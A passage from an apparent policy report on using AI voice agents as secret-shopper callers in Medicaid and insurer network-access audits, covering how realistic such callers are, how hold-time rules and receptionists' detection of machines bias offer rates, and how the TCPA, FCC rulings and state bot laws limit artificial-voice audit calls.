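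Wang and colleagues also tested three language models on 299 points in recorded conversations. Without instructions, the models produced almost no "um" or "uh". With instructions, two of the three put more than half of their fillers on the first word of a turn and then spoke fluently to the end. The researchers got a more even spread by having an ordinary program insert fillers and repeated words at random, except next to phone numbers and email addresses. An audit team could also keep them away from dates, doctors' names and plan names.

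The program sets how often the caller hesitates, and that rate may differ from real patients'. Wang and colleagues, who all worked for the telephone software company Dialpad, did not compare their results with human speech. Their caller waited at least half a second before replying, plus the time the models took, while people typically leave a gap of 110 to 130 milliseconds.

More lifelike speech can make a caller harder to serve. *SpokenUS* (2026) presents a simulated caller that interrupts, hesitates, spreads information over several turns and speaks with emotion. Voice agents performed worse with this caller than with other simulators. Human receptionists probably handle hesitant callers better than voice agents do, but a busy receptionist may still offer them less help.

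### How long the caller holds

The effect of waiting longer on hold is easier to calculate. Suppose patients hang up after 8 minutes on hold, while the synthetic caller waits 15, the longest hold that CMS allows in its marketplace surveys. Of 100 offices, 60 answer within 8 minutes, another 20 answer within 15, and the other 20 take longer or never answer. Of the offices that answer, 80% offer an appointment to a privately insured caller and 50% offer one to a Medicaid caller, regardless of the hold time.

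| Caller | Offices reached | Offers, private insurance | Offers, Medicaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who waits 8 minutes | 60 | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Synthetic caller that waits 15 minutes | 80 | 64 | 40 | 24 |

The audit would report that Medicaid patients can get an appointment at 40% of offices, when they could actually get one at only 30%. It would also overstate the gap between Medicaid and private insurance, at 24 percentage points instead of 18. The ratio would be right, because Medicaid callers get 62.5% as many offers as privately insured callers in both rows.

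The ratio is reliable only if slow offices treat Medicaid callers the way other offices do. Suppose the 20 slow offices gave Medicaid callers 16 offers, the same number they gave privately insured callers. The audit would then find the correct gap of 18 points (64 minus 46), but the ratio would rise to 72%.

Leaving out offices the caller couldn't reach would give 80% and 50% in both rows of the table. This removes the effect of the caller's patience but also hides the difficulty of getting through. *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* did this, excluding practices that callers failed to reach in up to three tries, a week apart.

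It is better for a synthetic caller to stay on hold and log the wait than to hang up when a patient would. Researchers can then work out the result for a patient who gives up after 8 minutes by counting every longer wait as a failure, and they can repeat the calculation for 5 or 12 minutes. If the caller hung up at 8 minutes, they couldn't tell what would have happened at 12. The longer waits are therefore useful, provided that the audit reports results for several waiting times.

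The 8 minutes is an assumption. A patient in severe pain may wait half an hour, while one on a short work break may hang up after three minutes and try again the next day. Long holds may be rare at many offices. *An opportunistic observational study of hospital switchboard hold messages* found a median of 65 seconds and a maximum of just under six minutes before an operator answered or the caller had to make a choice. The switchboard is only the first step in getting an appointment, though, and one hospital's system cut off a call after six minutes on hold for a ward.

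Human auditors can also wait on hold for a long time. In *Are Casinos Responsive To Customers Accessing Information about Self-Exclusion?*, research assistants who phoned casinos spent up to 14 minutes on hold. The protocol determines how long they wait, as it would for an AI caller.

Rules about repeat calls have a similar effect. In the German pharmacy study of emergency contraception, callers tried 402 pharmacies and reached 337 (84%) on the first attempt and 392 (98%) within three. A customer who called only once would have been less likely to get through than the audit's callers. The time of day also matters. *GP access for inclusion health groups* instructed callers to phone general practices three times outside the peak hour of 8 to 9 a.m., when many patients would be calling.

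### Human secret shoppers are actors too

Supporters of synthetic callers can reply that audits usually rely on human secret shoppers, who are also imitating patients. These shoppers follow scripts, don't need the appointment and have often made the same call dozens of times. *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such callers imitate customers by comparing 48 mystery-shopper calls to veterinary practices in the UK and Ireland with 63 calls from real pet owners.

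The real owners mostly wanted appointments, and they often described the animal's illness or said they were worried. The shoppers asked almost only about prices and procedures, although their instructions didn't require this, and none of them made an appointment. The shoppers' longest call lasted just over two and a half minutes, compared with almost six and a half for the owners.

An access audit would avoid the largest of these differences because its script makes every caller ask for an appointment, but it might not reproduce a real caller's worry. A scheduler who hears a frightened parent may look for a cancellation, but would not do so for a bored research assistant or a calm voice agent.

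Human callers have the advantage of bringing their own speech and experience, and researchers can recruit people who resemble the patients. Rankin and colleagues cite an audit that employed single, middle-aged Black men because they matched the people who had recently gained insurance in the area. Software would have to imitate such patients, and Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that it imitates some groups better than others. The veterinary study shows that human callers are an imperfect standard, but it does not show that language models are equally good callers.

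### What each kind of audit can still show

A standard caller may even be better for comparing offices. If every office hears the same request from an equally patient caller, differences in the results are more likely to come from the offices. An unusually polite caller would raise most offices' results but might hardly change their ranking.

An audit's ranking of offices can be misleading if callers face different obstacles at each one. Suppose one office answers in two minutes and has an appointment in 20 days, while another answers in 12 minutes and has one in five days. An audit whose AI caller holds for up to 15 minutes would rank the second office higher, but a patient who hangs up after eight minutes would never reach it. If the AI caller is always well prepared, an office that helps only well-prepared callers would also look as good as one that takes time with confused callers. Auditors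 could report hold times separately and give some personas incomplete information to see which offices help them.

The measured gap between Medicaid and private insurance is also partly valid even if the agent behaves unlike a real patient, because the same persona can make both calls. But Medicaid callers may meet more of the obstacles that a knowledgeable agent handles well, such as the wrong doctor's name on a card. The agent would then get appointments that a real patient would not, more often on Medicaid calls than on private ones, and the gap would look too small. Comparisons between languages or dialects are riskier, because the agent may imitate some speakers better than others. When the scheduler is also an AI, the audit may miss speech faults that appear only with real patients.

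The absolute chance that a patient gets care is the hardest result to defend, because it depends on things a synthetic caller can't show, such as how long patients wait, how often they call back and what they say after a refusal. A low rate is still more informative than a high one. If a caller who is patient, polite and well informed gets few appointment offers, ordinary patients will probably get fewer, unless the agent's own mistakes caused the failures. But an insurer that narrowly passes CMS's 90% mark might have fallen short with callers who didn't think to ask for another doctor.

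## What happens when the office notices a machine

A receptionist who thinks a synthetic caller is a machine might hang up, ask whether it is a robot, or carry on and offer a date. If offices treat callers they detect differently from patients, the audit's offer rate will partly reflect how they respond to machines. No known study has measured how often medical offices detect a synthetic caller or what they do next. The available evidence comes from listening tests, a telephone survey and companies that sell detection software.

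### What makes people suspect a machine

People may hear something odd in the voice, the timing or the conversation itself. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers talking to nine speech-to-speech systems from 2025, and raters scored the recordings on 18 features of human speech. The systems came close to people in logical coherence and remembering what the other speaker had said, but their rhythm was too regular and they stressed words weakly or in the wrong place. They also seldom said "um" or made breathing sounds.

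Timing is easier to notice in a live conversation. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI agents without telling them beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. The agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second between people. They also spoke 46% more words than the participants in about the same speaking time. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realized within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they never had.

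People would probably take longer to notice an AI on the telephone, because two of the three clues that participants mentioned most often were visual (unnatural movement and facial expressions), and the audio got the highest ratings for realism overall. The researchers also asked participants how long they took to realize that their partner was an AI, so anyone who hadn't noticed could learn it from the question. An Australian radio host took several minutes to realize that a "real estate assistant" on an ordinary phone call was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). In the Guinness survey, few pub staff seemed to notice that the caller was an AI.

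Some malfunctions are hard to miss. In the video calls, two agents switched to another language. Others said they wanted to end the conversation but had no way to hang up, so the goodbyes dragged on. Customers of Pindrop, a company that sells detection software, have reported automated callers that changed accent or adopted the employee's voice mid-call, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet.

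### Listening tests and busy phones

The largest recent listening test, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), was an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments. Each clip was equally likely to be real or to come from one of 138 speech systems. Players could replay a clip before answering and saw the correct answer afterwards. Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 voices for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), using software from ElevenLabs, which also supplied the platform for the Guinness calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues ran a much smaller test for *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), using the opening lines of scam calls read by people or synthetic voices.

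| Test | Listeners | Recordings | Correct on synthetic voices | Correct on human voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Single clips | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | Clips averaging 5 seconds | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Scam-call clips of 10 to 15 seconds | 37.5% for both kinds together | 37.5% for both kinds together |
| Li and colleagues | 397 | Dialogues, mostly 20 to 60 seconds | 69% to 93%, depending on the system | 87% in English, 70% in Chinese |

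In the game, players correctly identified only 61.3% of clips from commercial voice services, the kind an auditor would probably use, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Players have also become more suspicious of real people. Their accuracy on real voices was 72.7% in a 2021 version of the game and almost nine percentage points lower in the new one, while their accuracy on synthetic voices hardly changed.

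The systems that Li and colleagues tested were easier to spot, partly because they had to hold a conversation. Text-to-speech software reading scripted dialogues fooled more judges than most of the live systems did. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between turns, so the judges, unlike a receptionist, couldn't use slow replies as a clue.

In other ways the receptionist has a harder task. Listeners in these tests knew that some voices were artificial and only had to decide which. A receptionist may also be dealing with a patient at the desk and a calendar on the screen, and has no particular reason to suspect a machine. The telephone also transmits less of the sound. But a receptionist can ask an unexpected question and hear how the caller responds, and in the 2025 test people judged longer clips more accurately. The detection rate on real calls could therefore be higher or lower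 than any figure in the table.

Staff also have good reason not to act on a mild suspicion. If 10 of an office's next 1,000 callers were machines and the staff judged voices as well as the players in the game, they would suspect about seven of the machines and about 355 of the 990 people. Only 2% of the calls they suspected would come from machines, and an office that hung up on all of them would turn away more than a third of its human callers. Most offices would probably act only when they were much surer, for example after a long silence or a reply that made no sense.

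A short briefing would probably do little to help front-desk staff recognize a synthetic voice. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not help them tell those voices from human ones. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly in an experiment with English and Mandarin speech, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Longer experience may matter more. In tests by Li and colleagues, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

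### Detection software

Software can look for traces of synthesis in the sound, unusual behavior such as mechanical commands, and clues in the data that accompany a call. TribLive reports that Pindrop's system for health insurers runs in the background and combines the caller's voice and cadence with information from the phone carrier and the calling device. Pindrop (2026) advertises that it can recognize synthetic speech from two seconds of audio, with up to 99.2% accuracy. The company's newer product, BotStopper, also uses a registry of more than 5,000 AI voices to identify which one is calling, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*.

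Nearly all the evidence from health-care call centers comes from Pindrop, which sells software to detect such calls. Pindrop says that bot calls to one health-care organization peaked at 6,668 in a month and fell by 94.3% within four months of installing its software. Pindrop's *AI Attacks in Healthcare* (2026) reports more than 15,000 fraudulent bot calls to one customer since the summer of 2025. The company's researchers heard no speech defects or delays in these calls but noticed commands that seemed scripted. Software may therefore catch some callers that staff would not. UPMC, a large health system and insurer in Pennsylvania, and the state's Medicaid agency told TribLive that they had not seen many AI-generated fraud attempts.

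Independent results for other detectors are mixed. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid ran four off-the-shelf audio detectors on the recordings from their video calls. The best had an equal error rate of 23%, meaning that when it was set to make both kinds of error equally often, it missed 23% of the machines and flagged 23% of the people as machines. One detector that worked from transcripts had an equal error rate of 8% for agents from one company and 23% for agents from another. Müller and Choong's own audio detector correctly classified 94.5% of the clips in their game, but they caution that such detectors often do poorly on speech systems they were not trained on. Neither study tested Pindrop's product.

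When few callers are synthetic, many of the calls that even a very accurate detector flags will come from people. Pindrop claims a false-positive rate below 1% for a related product for online meetings, according to Biometric Update. At a rate of 1%, with 10 machines among 1,000 callers, the software would flag about 10 machines and 10 people. If an organization rejected every flagged call, about half of the rejected calls would be from patients.

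These accounts concern insurers and other large organizations, not doctors' front desks. A hospital system with a central scheduling line seems more likely than a small practice to buy software that detects synthetic callers. If that software blocked the audit's calls, the audit could record every clinician in the system as unreachable, even though patients could still book with them.

Vendors disagree about how much to block. Pindrop's chief executive says the company wants to learn which AI agent is calling and for whom, and that legitimate agents should be welcome. Reality Defender, another detection company, offers to identify synthetic voices before they reach the queue, but Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* notes the risk of turning away agents that call for real customers. A secret shopper would have trouble under either policy, because it represents no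 real patient.

### Hang-ups when a caller says it is an AI

Leybzon and colleagues provide some data on how people respond when a caller says it is an AI. In April 2025, their AI interviewer called 104 members of the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group of US adults paid to answer surveys. Seventy picked up. At the start of the call, they heard that they were speaking with an AI interviewer and had the chance to stop. Twenty-nine of the 70 (41%) hung up before answering a question, another 11 dropped out later, and 30 finished.

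These people should have been unusually willing, since they had chosen to take surveys by telephone, had completed at least one before, and had not opted out of automated surveys. But the study had no human callers for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 29 would have hung up on a person too. With only 70 people, the 41% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Receptionists might hang up less often, because answering the phone is their job and losing a call may mean losing a patient, or more often, because they never agreed to talk to a machine.

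How well the AI handles the conversation seems to affect whether people stay on the line. In the first round, in March, 42% of those who answered got past the introduction, compared with 59% in the second round, in April. Between the rounds, the developers reduced delays, stopped the voice from stuttering and had the interviewer speak up during long silences. But the second round also used different questions, took place on weekdays instead of over a weekend, and called the same 104 people again, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the improvements. People may be less patient with pauses once they know that the interviewer is an AI, according to research cited in *Mic Drop or Data Flop*.

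Suspicion does not always end a call. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people often went along with telephone scams even while voicing doubts. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked whether they would comply. The strongest predictor of their answers was how persuasive the caller seemed. A request for a checkup is much less alarming than a scam, so some receptionists may well offer an appointment to a caller they suspect is a machine.

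### How detection changes the offer rate

The effect on an audit depends on how many offices detect the caller and how those offices respond. Let p be the offer rate if no office detected the caller, d the share of offices that do, and q the offer rate after detection. If the offices that detect the caller are otherwise typical, then:

observed offer rate = (1 − d)p + dq

Suppose the true rate of appointment offers is 60%, one office in five detects that the caller is a machine, and 20% of those offices still offer an appointment. The audit would report a rate of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52, or 52%. With 10,000 independent calls, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 53%, so the estimate would look precise despite being eight points too low.

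The size of the error is d(p − q), so frequent detection does no harm if staff treat the caller as they would a patient. The table shows the observed rate when the true rate is 60%:

| Offices that detect the caller | All of them refuse (q = 0) | 20% still offer (q = 0.20) | No change in treatment (q = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 60% |

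A small error can still decide whether an insurer meets a 90% pass mark. An insurer with a true compliance rate of 92% would score 87.4% if 5% of offices recognized the caller as a machine and hung up, and the contractor counted those calls as failures. An office that suspected an audit might instead be more helpful than usual, which would raise the score.

Suspicious receptionists will also mistake some real patients for machines, and the appointments those patients lose are part of the access problem. If offices mistook 5% of patients for machines and treated them like the voice agents they detected, patients' offer rate would be 58%, and the audit's 52% would be six points too low instead of eight.

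Excluding calls in which staff voiced suspicion would not reliably correct the result, because offices that listen closely may also try harder to find a slot. Suppose 20% of offices detect the caller. If those offices would offer appointments to 80% of real patients and the rest would offer them to 55%, the overall rate is 60%, but excluding the detected calls gives 55%. Auditors also may not know which calls to exclude, since a receptionist who suspects a machine may say "we're not taking new patients" and hang up without mentioning it.

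### Gaps between groups and over time

Detection distorts comparisons between insurance plans less if it is equally common for both. Suppose that, without detection, offices would offer appointments to 70% of privately insured callers and 50% of Medicaid callers. If 20% of offices recognize both callers as machines and then offer each an appointment 20% of the time, the audit would report 60% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 because those offices treat both callers alike. If they still favored private insurance by 20 points, the gap would stay at 20.

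If offices detect AI callers more often in one insurance group than in another, an audit can show a gap in access that doesn't exist. Suppose the true rate of appointment offers is 60% for both groups, but offices detect 10% of the privately insured callers and 30% of the Medicaid callers. If detected callers get offers only 20% of the time, the measured rates would be 56% for private insurance and 48% for Medicaid, a false gap of eight percentage points. Medicaid callers could well be easier to detect, because their calls often involve extra questions about plans and cards, and each answer gives the receptionist another chance to notice the machine.

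Unequal detection can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true rates are 70% for privately insured callers and 50% for Medicaid callers. If offices detected 40% of the privately insured callers and none of the Medicaid callers, the audit would report 50% for both groups. Detection can be unequal even when both calls use the same voice, since the conversations may go differently.

Comparisons between accents are even riskier. Müller and Choong cite research by Warren and colleagues in which preconceptions about accents misled listeners trying to identify synthetic voices. An audit might therefore wrongly conclude that offices turn away callers with a certain accent, when staff were only quicker to suspect that the voice was synthetic.

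Changes in detection can also look like changes in access. If the true rate stayed at 60% while detection rose from 10% one year to 30% the next, the reported rate would fall from 56% to 48%, again assuming a 20% offer rate after detection. Better voices could reduce detection and make access appear to improve. A state that repeats its survey every year would need to know how detection had changed to interpret the trend.

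### What a caller that discloses can measure

A synthetic caller could avoid the problem of detection by saying at the start that it is an AI. It could then either disclose that the call is a survey, which would make it a revealed caller, or hide that and claim to be an assistant booking for a patient. Results from these two approaches would mean different things.

Revealed callers often get better results than secret shoppers, but the reason is not always clear. The National Health Law Program's *Secret Shopper Surveys* points out that offices may be more accommodating to a known evaluator. It also notes that some offices won't schedule an appointment without proof of identity, which a fictitious patient can't supply. In that case, secret shoppers would understate access for real members, who have a card to show, so the higher result from revealed callers is not necessarily wrong.

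States have used both secret shoppers and revealed callers. Ohio compared the two in 2019, according to NHeLP (2024). NH Medicaid Quality's *Medicaid Secret Shopper/Revealed Caller Surveys* lists several New Hampshire surveys of each kind between 2015 and 2024. Comparing results from different years would mix the effect of disclosure with the effect of changes in the networks. A fair test needs both kinds of call in the same period, to offices chosen at random from the same list.

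Questions asked openly can still reveal a gap between insurance types. *QuickStats* (2017) reports that in a 2015 national survey, 94.2% of the primary care physicians who were taking new patients said they accepted new privately insured patients, and 71.6% said they accepted new Medicaid patients. Many physicians were evidently willing to admit that they did not accept new Medicaid patients. But these answers describe policies, and a practice that accepts Medicaid may still have no opening for two months.

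A revealed AI caller would be most useful for checking facts, such as the directory details that the federal Medicaid surveys will have to verify. Staff have little reason to give a survey the wrong address, but they may overstate their willingness to take new patients. The caller can also measure time spent in the phone tree and on hold, because nobody has heard the disclosure yet. The waiting time for an appointment is harder to measure, since the receptionist may guess instead of checking the calendar. The Medicaid rule calls for secret shoppers, so a state could use revealed calls only to supplement secret shopper calls.

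UnitedHealth is already testing AI agents that request appointments on behalf of its members, so offices will have to decide how to treat these callers. If every office in an audit knows that the caller is an AI acting for a patient, d equals 1 and the formula reduces to q. The audit then measures how often offices offer appointments to patients who have an AI call for them, which may differ greatly from how often they offer appointments to patients who make the call themselves.

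The same calls could help estimate the bias in an undisclosed audit. Researchers would randomly assign each office to receive a call from an AI that discloses what it is or from one that does not, with the same voice and an otherwise identical script. If the rates were 50% and 60%, they would again need about 385 offices per version. The comparison would understate the effect of detection, because some offices would recognize the undisclosed caller anyway. In the earlier example, the rates would be 52% and 20%, a difference of 32 points, when the true effect is 40. A receptionist may also be kinder to an AI that discloses what it is than to one caught pretending to be a patient, so the 20% rate might not apply to both.

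## Legal limits on automated, deceptive and recorded calls

Posing as a patient is not in itself illegal in the United States. In Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies (1995), a television program had sent people with hidden cameras into eye clinics to pose as patients. A federal appeals court found neither trespass nor invasion of privacy, even though the clinics didn't know why the visitors had come. Human secret shoppers have the same latitude, but AI callers face further limits because federal telephone law restricts artificial voices, even in calls that sell nothing.

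### AI voices count as artificial

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress did not define an artificial voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the act, ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that the phrase covers current AI technologies that generate human voices. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking.

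A synthetic caller can answer questions like a person, but the ruling makes no exception for technology said to be equivalent to a live agent. The FCC relied on an earlier decision that the act covers soundboard calls, even though a human operator chooses which recorded clips to play during the call.

An audit might have AI write the replies and a person read them aloud. The voice is then human, so the restriction doesn't apply. If software instead changes how a human caller sounds, the FCC's reasoning fits less well, because a person is still speaking. No court is known to have decided such a case.

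The soundboard decision suggests that having a person dial and greet the receptionist before the AI takes over would not be enough to take a call outside the act. An auditor might defend this approach by citing Howard v. Republican National Committee, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in January 2026. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court held that the act regulates how a caller makes or initiates a call, so it did not cover a text message containing a video that the recipient had to press to play. An audit call differs because the receptionist doesn't choose to play the AI's voice.

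### Which lines need consent

*Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, govinfo's edition of the statute, does not include ordinary business landlines in the act's list of protected lines. Congress told the FCC only to consider a rule that would help businesses avoid artificial-voice calls. The FCC's consent rules, in the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, contain no general ban on such calls to business landlines. Under federal law, a synthetic caller can therefore phone a clinic's ordinary landline without consent.

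The law is less certain for calls to toll-free numbers. The act requires consent for calls to "any service for which the called party is charged for the call". The owner of a toll-free number pays for incoming calls, and some internet phone plans charge by the minute. Read literally, the act could cover a hospital system's toll-free scheduling line, so an auditor would be safer dialing a local number if the office has one.

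The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for calls to "any emergency line" of a medical office. This does not normally include a number that patients use to book routine visits. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, a law firm's guide, shortens the category to examples such as a hospital or a doctor's office, which could be misread as covering every call to a medical office.

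However, some small practices use one number for both appointments and urgent calls. A summary from the federal Administration for Community Living quotes Congress's finding that tying up an emergency or medical assistance line is a risk to public safety. That concern could apply to a shared line. An auditor can reduce the risk by excluding numbers that a directory labels as urgent or after-hours and never choosing the emergency option in a phone tree.

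The act also requires consent for calls to patient rooms in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places. An access audit has no reason to call a patient room, but could reach one through a wrong listing. If this happens, the software should apologize and end the call, although the call may already have broken the rule.

For mobile phones, the act requires consent whether the owner uses the phone for work or private life. The FCC has exempted some calls, including certain bank fraud alerts and messages from health-care providers to patients who gave their numbers, but none of the exemptions covers calls to clinicians about access. The exception for emergencies does not cover them either. The FCC defines emergency calls as those "made necessary in any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers", and a fictitious patient's request for a routine visit hardly meets that definition.

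The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for $500 per violation, or for actual losses if greater. A court can triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. Automating 10,000 calls would save about $58,500 at the rough costs used earlier, $6.60 for a human call and 75 cents for an automated one. Damages for 117 unlawful calls at $500 each, just over 1% of the total, would equal that saving.

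Companies that call businesses can also face such suits. *DENIED!* (Iryna, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a court refused to dismiss a case against Abstrakt, a marketing company that calls businesses, over its alleged use of "voicemail drops", or prerecorded messages. The decision did not establish that Abstrakt broke the law, but it shows that a caller may have to pay for a defense well before a court decides who is right.

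### The solo therapist with a mobile phone

Solo therapists often have no receptionist and may use a mobile as their only office phone. They are also among the clinicians an audit most needs to reach, because ghost networks are a particular problem in mental health care. A synthetic caller needs the therapist's prior express consent to call that mobile, though a human secret shopper could call it without consent.

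An auditor could argue that therapists consent by publishing their numbers. The FCC has long held that people who knowingly give out a number invite calls to it, unless they say otherwise. But a therapist who lists a mobile number in an insurer's directory is inviting calls from patients, and may not have meant to invite calls from an AI posing as a patient. The act does not define prior express consent, so a court would have to decide whether the listing covers such calls.

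Consent in advance would be safer. An insurer could add a clause to its network contracts in which therapists agree to occasional test calls with AI voices. They would know that such calls were possible but not when to expect one. The clause would have to cover the auditor and the number dialed, and therapists could later withdraw their consent.

A clinician who signs the clause cannot consent for someone else who now has the listed number. Directories with many errors contain such numbers, and some of them will be private mobiles. The more errors a directory has, the more often an audit that relied on such clauses would call people who never agreed to be called.

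Auditors could instead check whether each number is a landline or a mobile before dialing, and have people call the mobiles. They would have to repeat the check during a marketplace survey, which can run for five months, because clinics can move a landline number to a mobile service. The FCC protects voice callers for 15 days after such a move if they did not know about it and the number is not on a do-not-call list.

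Leaving out mobiles could bias the results. Suppose 40% of a network's therapists use mobiles, and 30% of those therapists offer an appointment, compared with 60% of the rest. The true offer rate is 48%, but an audit limited to landlines would report 60%. Humans could call the mobiles instead, but any difference between human and synthetic callers would then be mixed up with the difference between solo therapists and larger practices.

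The FCC's rules let callers use an artificial voice on a residential line, such as a therapist's home landline, without consent up to three times in 30 days if the call contains no advertising or telemarketing. CMS's limit of three attempts fits this rule, but paired calls two weeks apart could require six attempts in the same period. The caller must also offer an automated way to opt out within two seconds of identifying itself. A real patient wouldn't do that, so a secret shopper cannot use this exemption without being exposed.

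### The duty to say who is calling

Even when consent isn't needed, the FCC's rules require every artificial-voice message to begin by identifying the business, person or other entity responsible for the call. A business must use its registered name. The message must also give that party's telephone number, during the call or at the end. These requirements apply to calls to business landlines too.

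Read literally, the rule prevents a contractor from using a synthetic caller as a secret shopper on any US phone line, because the caller must begin by identifying the company responsible. Opening with "This is Northside Survey Research" would reveal to the receptionist that the caller isn't an ordinary patient, and opening with a fictitious patient's name instead would break the rule.

The rule refers to all artificial-voice messages, and the FCC's 2024 ruling rejects special treatment for technology that imitates a live agent. Both points make it harder for auditors to defend a narrower reading. They could argue that the rule covers only "messages", and that a two-way conversation may seem different from a recording. They could also cite the FCC's statement in the ruling that the requirements apply to outbound AI-voice calls "to consumers", whereas a receptionist answers on behalf of a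 business.

An individual researcher or journalist may be better able to comply without revealing the audit. If Jane Miller is personally responsible for the calls, her agent could say "This is Jane Miller" and leave her real number before hanging up, which might satisfy the wording of the rule. This would not work for a company or university that runs the calls, and thousands of calls in one person's name would soon attract attention. No known decision approves or rejects the approach.

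A clinic probably couldn't sue over missing identification alone, because its right to sue covers violations of the part of the act that deals with consent, and the identification standards come from another part. But the FCC can impose penalties, and a state can sue over a pattern of unlawful calls and claim $500 for each violation.

CMS or a state could ask the FCC to exempt audits, but the FCC's power to do so is doubtful. The act lets it waive the consent requirement for some calls to homes and mobiles, but Congress told it to apply the identification requirement to all artificial-voice messages. In 2024, the FCC nevertheless proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from both requirements, relying on its powers over calls to homes and mobiles. It has not adopted a similar exemption for audits.

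### What became of the FCC's AI proposals

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules specifically for AI calls (Federal Register, 2024). Callers would have to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI-generated technology. When asking for consent to artificial-voice calls, they would also have to explain that these might include AI calls. The FCC acknowledged that its existing rules did not require callers to name the technology. It also noted that the TCPA does not cover technology that answers incoming calls, so the act does not apply to AI schedulers.

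The comment period ended in October 2024. No known order adopts or withdraws the proposal, and on July 20, 2026, the rule's paragraphs on consent and identification still did not include the proposed duty. For now, federal telephone law requires a synthetic caller to say who is responsible for the call but not that it is a machine.

The FCC's priorities have since changed. Brendan Carr, now its chairman, warned in 2024 against overregulating AI, according to JD Supra. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) describes the FCC's October 2025 proposals to simplify or drop several older robocall rules. One proposal would amend the part of the identification rule that requires prerecorded calls to give a phone number. The act would still require callers to state their identity.

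On September 30, 2026, the FCC adopted new rules on how people withdraw consent, and they took effect on November 25. National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) reports that callers may now limit people to certain automated opt-out methods if they clearly disclose the method on each call. A secret shopper can't make that disclosure, so if a therapist who had consented through a contract told the caller to stop phoning, the auditor would probably have to treat this as withdrawing consent.

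In August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The group argued that this would make polls more accurate by reaching more voters, according to KSAT's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

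The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on October 20. Cole's *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules* (2026) reports that the FCC said the same day that it did not intend to propose such a change before the November elections. Auditors could make a similar argument about accuracy, and they would make far fewer calls than political campaigns. But granting the petition would not have helped auditors, because it concerned political calls.

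### How far courts must follow the FCC

Until 2025, many federal trial courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ended this on June 20, 2025, in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a dispute about fax advertisements. Trial courts must now interpret the act themselves, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) describes a court that did this in a case about text messages, starting from the wording of the act.

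Federal courts have disagreed about whether text messages count as calls in private do-not-call claims. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* reports that a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's view that they do. A federal trial court in Texas had decided in January 2026 that texts were calls under the same provision, according to National Law Review. If courts split similarly over AI voices, a company that audits clinics nationwide could find that the same script is lawful in one region and unlawful in another.

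The law firm Troutman includes the AI-voice ruling among the FCC orders that defendants may now challenge. A challenge to its central point, that AI voices count as artificial, would probably fail because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The ruling also cites a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". Courts have more room to disagree about toll-free numbers, shared emergency lines and whether a directory listing amounts to consent.

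Auditors can't fully rely on favorable FCC interpretations either. If the FCC declared that a conversation was not a "message", for example, a court could still disagree. An exemption that the FCC adopts under express authority from Congress should be more secure than its interpretation of a word.

### State laws on bots and artificial voices

The TCPA allows states to set stricter rules for artificial-voice calls made within their borders. An auditor therefore has to check both federal rules and the law where each office is located.

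Most of the bot-disclosure laws that states had passed by the end of 2025 protect consumers from businesses, whereas in an audit the machine plays the consumer:

- California's 2018 bot law covers online bots that mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It does not cover a telephone call asking for an appointment.
- Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a person clearly asks. An auditor sells nothing to the receptionist, so the law probably doesn't apply.
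- Maine requires notice when a business uses AI to deal with consumers in a way that could make them think they are talking to a person. A receptionist at work is not an obvious example of a consumer.

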